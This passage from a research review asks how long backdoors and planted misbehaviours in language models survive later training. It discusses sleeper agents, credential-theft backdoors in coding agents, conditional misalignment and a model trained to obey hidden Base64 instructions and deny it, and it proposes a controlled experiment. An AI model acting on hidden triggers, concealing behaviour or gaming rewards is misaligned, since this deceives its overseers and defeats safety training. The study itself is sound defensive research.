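In a further experiment, Sanderson and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence. A backdoor planted during SFT largely disappeared during clean DPO and did not return in PPO, even though the PPO data was poisoned. A backdoor planted during DPO carried over into PPO. The later backdoor had avoided the clean DPO stage that suppressed the earlier one, and the poisoned PPO data could reinforce it. The two backdoors also came from different training methods. The result therefore reflects everything that happened after insertion, not just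 the backdoor's position in the sequence.

*Backdoor4Good* tested how two kinds of later training data affect harmless or useful behaviours that depend on a trigger. The researchers used LoRA to train four assistants on four behaviours: a safety refusal, a friendly style, a statement of who had configured the model, and access to medical answers. Each behaviour had 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples. Further training on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, mostly preserved the behaviours, while training on code tended to weaken them. In some models, the safety refusal was more sensitive to further training than the other behaviours.

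This may seem odd, because general instructions resemble the triggered prompts more closely than code does. Resemblance makes a change in the model's answers more likely to carry over to triggered prompts, but it also means the model may already answer the new data well and so need little change. Dolly may have required little change and code more. Pirate answers combine familiar prompts with a large change in style, which would explain why they are so effective.

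The researchers also suggest that the system prompt, which contained the trigger, affects whether the behaviours survive. They expect the behaviours to last best when later training leaves the system prompt unchanged, and to weaken when the new data includes strong system instructions.

The training that follows a backdoor can differ greatly depending on whether the backdoor was inserted early or late. A model backdoored during pretraining is later trained on general conversation, code, mathematics and safety data before release, while one backdoored late may be trained on only a single narrow dataset afterwards. A fair comparison would have to match the content of this later training as well as the amount.

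### Learning rate and reinforcement learning

The learning rate affects how much a stage damages earlier learning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate substantially reduced the loss of general abilities when they trained models on a specialised subject. A smaller learning rate could also help a backdoor survive later training, although they did not test this.

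The learning rate also complicates the results of *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, where clean SFT removed most of the credential-theft backdoor and RL barely changed what was left. RL used far fewer updates than SFT and a learning rate at least 100 times lower. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate was at least 2,000 times larger for SFT, so RL may have left the remaining backdoor in place because it hardly changed the weights.

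The training method probably matters too. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with RL and with SFT, using similar settings. RL brought smaller gains than SFT and did less harm to other abilities, which agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found. Neither experiment involved a trigger.

However, RL can also suppress a backdoor, as PPO did almost completely in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment. That PPO run trained on harmful requests, while the coding agents trained on software repairs. Its learning rate was also 160 times higher, though it applied to LoRA weights, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Together, these differences could easily matter more than the fact that both stages used RL.

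Published recipes often put SFT before RL, so a behaviour inserted early may go through SFT while one inserted late does not. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), SFT strongly influences Gemini's safety, but this may not hold for other models. If it does, what matters most would be whether a behaviour was inserted before or after SFT, and much of the apparent effect of order would come from SFT itself.

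### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Only some of these results use measures close enough to set side by side. The table gives differences in percentage points between final rates.

| What changed | Behaviour measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, in a pretraining backdoor (Hu and colleagues) | Running a script, single attempt | 49 |
| Random seed, in a smaller model (Hu and colleagues) | Running a script, any of 32 attempts | up to 59 |
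| Division of the data, 3B coding agent (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*) | Credential theft after SFT | 41 |
| New data or repeated data, 7B coding agent (same paper) | Credential theft after further SFT | 14 |
| Order of safety text and web text (Lu and colleagues) | Loss of refusals, no trigger | 15 |

The third row comes from an earlier version of the credential-theft experiment, which divided the same kind of agent records differently between insertion, testing and clean SFT. It used the same training settings, but the trigger rate after SFT was 49% for the 3B model, compared with 8% in the later version, and 40% for the 7B model, compared with 20%. Some tasks in the earlier version appeared in more than one part of the data, but the insertion and SFT parts shared only two complete records. Shared tasks, different test prompts or chance could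 explain the gap.

For the fourth row, the researchers took a 7B model whose trigger rate had settled at 17%. Training it again on the same SFT data left the rate at 16%, while training it on records new to the model lowered the rate to 2%. Novelty may not be the whole reason, because the new records also showed failed repairs and that run lasted almost four times as long. Even so, a backdoor trained in early is likely to be followed by much more new data than one trained in late, and this could weaken it for reasons other than its position.

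The fifteen-backdoor results cannot go in the table because their score combines the trigger rate with mathematics performance, so a gap in that score between LoRA and full-weight insertion cannot be converted into percentage points of either one. The gap that Lu and colleagues measured is also a poor proxy for the effect of order on backdoors, since it concerns refusals on ordinary prompts.

The recipe's large effects do not show that order has a small effect. A choice seems to matter more when researchers vary it more widely, and changing the trigger from a common file path to rare punctuation is a big change. Order could still shift every backdoor by 20 points in the same direction, and comparisons across papers would not reveal it. The experiments that moved music data between stages are also evidence that order has some effect, though nobody has repeated them with a trigger.

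Some recipe choices also cannot be separated from the stage in practice. An attacker who poisons pretraining data, for example, cannot avoid full-weight training and a long schedule, or control the SFT that follows. A developer assessing the danger of such an attack therefore needs to know the combined effect of position and recipe. Testing whether order itself protects a behaviour requires holding the recipe fixed, even if that makes the experiment less like real training.

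## What persistence results from model organisms show

Researchers plant bad behaviours in models mainly to learn about bad behaviours that arise on their own. They reason that if a planted behaviour survived safety training, a similar unplanted one would too. But the two would have different training histories. If the stage at which a behaviour forms affects how long it lasts, one fine-tuned into a finished assistant may be a poor guide to one that formed gradually.

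### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Sleeper Agents shows at least that standard safety training can miss a conditional behaviour when the safety data never contain the trigger. One example is enough to prove this modest claim. A developer whose model behaves well after such training therefore can't conclude that it has no hidden behaviour. The result was not obvious. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed it with thought safety training could never affect behaviour on a trigger it didn't include, while the other half expected the training to generalise. In the experiment, it generalised in some cases but not others.

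Hubinger compared building model organisms to giving mice a disease to test treatments. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but the mice still give researchers something concrete to study. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that naturally arising deception might be stored in the weights differently, in a form that safety training removes more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible and said it could be either more or less robust than deception trained in deliberately.

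One argument for expecting more persistence in more capable models is that the model organisms reasoned clumsily about deception, for example by inventing the numbers in their calculations, and the behaviour was still hard to remove. This is weak evidence, because the distilled versions kept the behaviour without writing any reasoning.

A natural behaviour might also form during safety training, for example in a recipe like Olmo 3's, which spreads safety examples over several stages. Regular correction could keep such a behaviour weak. But any natural behaviour that remains at the end has survived that correction, whereas a planted one has faced none when safety training begins. The remaining natural behaviours could therefore be more resistant to safety training than planted ones, even if most natural behaviours are fragile.

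An early critic of Sleeper Agents argued that if Anthropic had mixed the backdoor examples with the safety data, the model would obviously have learned to behave differently in different years. The critic concluded that the experiment showed only that the order of the examples hardly matters. Hubinger replied that order usually matters a great deal in fine-tuning, so it would be significant if it did not matter here. The two-weight model is consistent with the critic's view, but Sleeper Agents tested only one of the two orders.

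### Triggers that nobody chose

Some conditional behaviours appear without anyone choosing a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as code with security flaws, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary helpful and harmless conversations prevents this. In one version they mixed the conversations with the insecure code, and in another they trained on the code first, then on up to 10,000 conversations.

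With either order, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with such a prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without one. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

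The good examples corrected the model's general conduct but left the misbehaviour in contexts like those of the bad data. This supports the defenders' modest claim better than another planted backdoor would. Dubiński and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after RL from human feedback. But Dubiński's team acknowledges that its own setup was small and artificial, and it chose the bad data itself.

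### What a fragile organism can and can't show

Conversely, if safety training easily removes a planted behaviour, it might also remove a natural one. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* considers this possibility because ordinary training has removed backdoors from some smaller sleeper agents, but it cautions that model organisms may be too shallow to resemble a model that really schemes.

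Two studies prompted de la Fuente and Conmy to test whether good conduct survives later training. One of them, from June 2026, shows how a fragile model organism can mislead. Its researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. One instruction was to answer in Polish. They also trained the model to deny that it had followed any hidden instruction. On new prompts, it obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to fewer than 1%.

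The researchers then applied self-report fine-tuning, a method meant to make models more honest. In half of the training examples, a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question and admits the error when asked. In the other half, it answers correctly and says so.

Afterwards the model confessed on 59% of the prompts with a hidden instruction, but it now obeyed only 8% of those instructions, so most of the confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of the prompts with no hidden instruction.

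Training on just 500 ordinary instructions also reduced obedience from 82% to 8%, so the effect was not specific to honesty training. In a smaller Llama model, no LoRA rank from 8 to 256 prevented the collapse. An auditor looking only at confessions would credit the method with uncovering a deception that it had mostly erased. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure the hidden behaviour again after the audit and count separately the confessions that occur alongside it.

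These results don't show that later training would remove natural deception as easily. Obeying encoded instructions was a new and narrow skill, and nothing in the later training reinforced it. A false belief planted in a Qwen model, that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, lasted somewhat better. Ordinary training reduced the share of answers expressing it from 77% to 29%. The models also differed, so the kind of behaviour may not fully explain why the belief lasted better.

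*Three types of model organism* helps explain why the two inferences are not equally strong. Researchers design worst-case organisms, such as sleeper agents, to be harder to correct than any real model. They make natural organisms through plausible changes to ordinary training, and constructed organisms by training in the property they want to study. Correcting a worst-case organism is reassuring only if it really is harder to correct than a real model, and there is little reason to believe it is if 500 ordinary examples can remove its trained-in behaviour. A commenter on the post adds that model organisms can show that a kind of failure exists but can never rule it out.

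Redwood Research suggests also studying habits that models already have from their normal training, such as cheating on graded tasks, flattering users or refusing harmful requests. Researchers could try to train these habits away and see how far the change generalises. The habits have a realistic training history, although many have no hidden trigger.

### Fifty-four organisms and seven methods

Szablewski and colleagues presented 54 organisms built with seven training methods at ICML 2026. Besides the submarine and Italian-food behaviours, they trained in false facts about baking cakes. A later version of the paper has 61 organisms, plus 96 more that learned a behaviour from another organism's answers.

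Szablewski and colleagues built one version of each behaviour into the original DPO stage. They made six others by adding the behaviour to the finished assistant through DPO, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour had similar trigger rates, almost all within 6 percentage points of the version from the original DPO stage. On average, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

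They then used four techniques to try to discover each behaviour from the model's internal activity. Success varied widely between models with matched trigger rates, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the technique. The random order of the training data probably doesn't explain these differences, because retraining the cake organisms on shuffled data changed their scores much less than changing the method did. Generating the training data in another way made the submarine behaviour harder to find.

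Organisms with such different internals could easily differ in persistence too, so a result from one construction method may not hold for another. A behaviour that is hard to find might be spread through the model and long-lasting, or weak and easily lost. Since the organisms are public, someone could give them all the same safety training and compare which behaviours remain.

Szablewski and colleagues also addressed only part of the question of order. The earliest stage at which they inserted a behaviour was DPO, after SFT. They expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect but have not tested this. Their models had only about a billion weights, and all three behaviours were harmless.

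### Organisms damaged by their own training

Inserting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model, and a trigger rate does not measure that damage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two of the cake organisms that each showed the behaviour about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other broke down into repetition.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 note that found similar damage in many released organisms. Most did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from and expressed less consistent preferences. None matched its original model on the full set of tests. One group of organisms mentioned the fictional AI model or company from their training documents in 15% of their answers, often with no connection to the question. Some readers objected that not every organism needs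 to be a good assistant.

The damage matters for persistence tests because later training tends to repair it. In the two-weight model, suppose that inserting a backdoor leaves the weights at (0.5, −1.5). The triggered output is −1, as in the healthy organism at (1, −2), but the plain output is 0.5 instead of 1. Ordinary training then raises w_c to 1, which weakens the triggered output to −0.5, while the same training leaves the healthy organism's backdoor unchanged. A damaged organism can therefore look fragile because it had more to relearn, even if the part that responds to the trigger is just as strong.

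Changing the training method can avoid some damage. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms with DPO instead of SFT, which brought their general knowledge and conversation closer to the original model's. But a stronger behaviour may come with more damage. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training examples rewritten by another model produced stronger traits than examples rewritten by the model being trained, but preserved less of the trained model's scientific ability.

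Small features of the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of an apparent change in behaviour to the length of the training responses, and warns that such details can affect whether misalignment looks permanent or reversible.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody has yet published a controlled test of all three positions, but one is feasible with a small open model such as OLMo 2 1B, whose base version and training data are public. The test would need two sets of assistant data, P and Q, of the same size and kind but with different examples.

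| Version | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Early | behaviour → Q → safety training |
| Mixed | Q with the behaviour shuffled in → safety training |
| Late | Q → behaviour → safety training |
| Late, with equal later training | P → behaviour → Q → safety training |
| Clean | Q → safety training |

The early version and the fourth version have the same training after the insertion, so comparing them shows whether it matters that the model was already an assistant. Comparing the two late versions shows the effect of the extra training. The same data will change the weights by different amounts, however, because a base model has more to learn from Q than a finished assistant does. The researchers should therefore record how far the weights move as well as the number of updates.

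All versions would use the same behaviour examples, including normal answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The set should be small, because the normal answers also give the base model a little assistant tuning. Every stage would train all the weights with the same optimiser but have its own learning-rate schedule, so that the last examples still have an effect.

An experiment needs at least two behaviours, such as saying a harmless fixed phrase and complying with harmful requests. Compliance may depend more on whether the model has already learned to refuse.

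Researchers should match trigger rates just before safety training, because the rates that Hu and colleagues measured right after pretraining were misleadingly low. But increasing the amount of early behaviour data until the rates match also makes up for whatever assistant tuning destroyed. The experiment should therefore run once with equal amounts of behaviour data and once with equal trigger rates. A target rate of about 80% would be better than 100%, which would hide differences in strength.

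The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary by chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per version is

n ≈ 16 σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference worth detecting. The three final rates of Hu and colleagues' model with 1.7 billion weights had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much variation, detecting a 15-point effect would take 64 runs per version, but a 40-point effect would take only 9. Starting from one base model and matching the trigger rates should reduce the variation. Ten runs would be enough for a 15-point effect if the standard deviation were below 12. The researchers should then repeat the main comparison on a second base model, since ten runs from one pretraining run cannot show how much pretraining itself matters.

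*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows why experiments need several seeds and several behaviours. It reports about 25 runs for each combination of organism and later training method. One method reduced cheating for reward by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but reduced flattery by only 1.7 points. Another method reduced cheating by 11.6 points and raised flattery by 7.8.

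The researchers would then train three copies of each finished model on safety data without the trigger, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with RL. They would train a fourth copy on pirate-style answers to measure how much of the behaviour is removed by training unrelated to safety. They should test the models after every stage. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a similar schedule, introducing safety data at different times and testing the models after pretraining, instruction tuning and further training on mathematics.

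The last step is to try to bring the behaviour back, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a procedure for this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to choose a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it, then suppressed the behaviour with several methods under matched training budgets, running each method with three seeds. They then trained the models further, either on the data that originally taught the behaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

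Hints misled GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, 26.1% of the time before anyone had trained it to follow them. After that training the rate was 70.3%, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then cut it to 5.9%. He et al. found that suppression by SFT was often shallow and easy to reverse, although in a smaller Qwen model it withstood extensive retraining on the original data better than their own method did.

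If the behaviour returns after retraining on the original data, that counts as evidence of suppression only if the clean model learns the behaviour more slowly from the same examples. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour returns after training on the unrelated reasoning data.

### What each result would mean

| Result after safety training | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| The early version keeps more of the behaviour than the late version with equal later training, for both behaviours and most kinds of safety training | Early training lasts longer |
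| The late version keeps the most, and equal later training brings it down to about the early version's level | The most recent training decides |
| The versions differ little, or their ranking changes with the behaviour or safety method, and those choices have larger effects | The recipe matters more than the order |

A few noisy runs would also show no clear difference, so only a precise experiment could support the last answer. If both late versions keep more of the behaviour than the early one, and equalising the amount of later training doesn't change this, the advantage comes from inserting the behaviour into a finished assistant. The two-weight model predicts this result for an ordinary backdoor.

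Trying to bring the behaviour back could change how we interpret any of these results. If the versions differ after safety training but the behaviour returns equally well in all of them, order affected how visible the behaviour was, but there is no sign that order affected how much of it remained. If the behaviour returns in only one version, safety training probably removed more of it from the others.

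### What a persistence report should disclose

In a survey of eleven earlier studies of organisms, Wang and colleagues found that all of them reported how often the behaviour appeared. Four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. A study of persistence needs to give those results and also describe the order of training in enough detail for others to compare it with their own:

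- The full sequence of stages, including whether the starting model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and whether any safety data came before or alongside the behaviour.
- How the behaviour went in: the number of triggered and normal examples, who wrote the answers, whether training changed all the weights or used LoRA, and how long it continued after the trigger rate stopped rising.
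- Everything between the insertion and the final test, with the data, number of updates, learning rate and training method of each stage, and whether any of the data contained the trigger or the kind of request it affects.
- Trigger rates before and after every stage, the counting rule, the rate without the trigger, and the rates of a comparison model that had the same training without the behaviour.
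- The model's ordinary abilities before insertion, after insertion and after safety training.
- The number of seeds, the result of each run, and which stages the seeds changed.
- The effect of a simple training method unrelated to safety, and the result of an attempt to bring the behaviour back.
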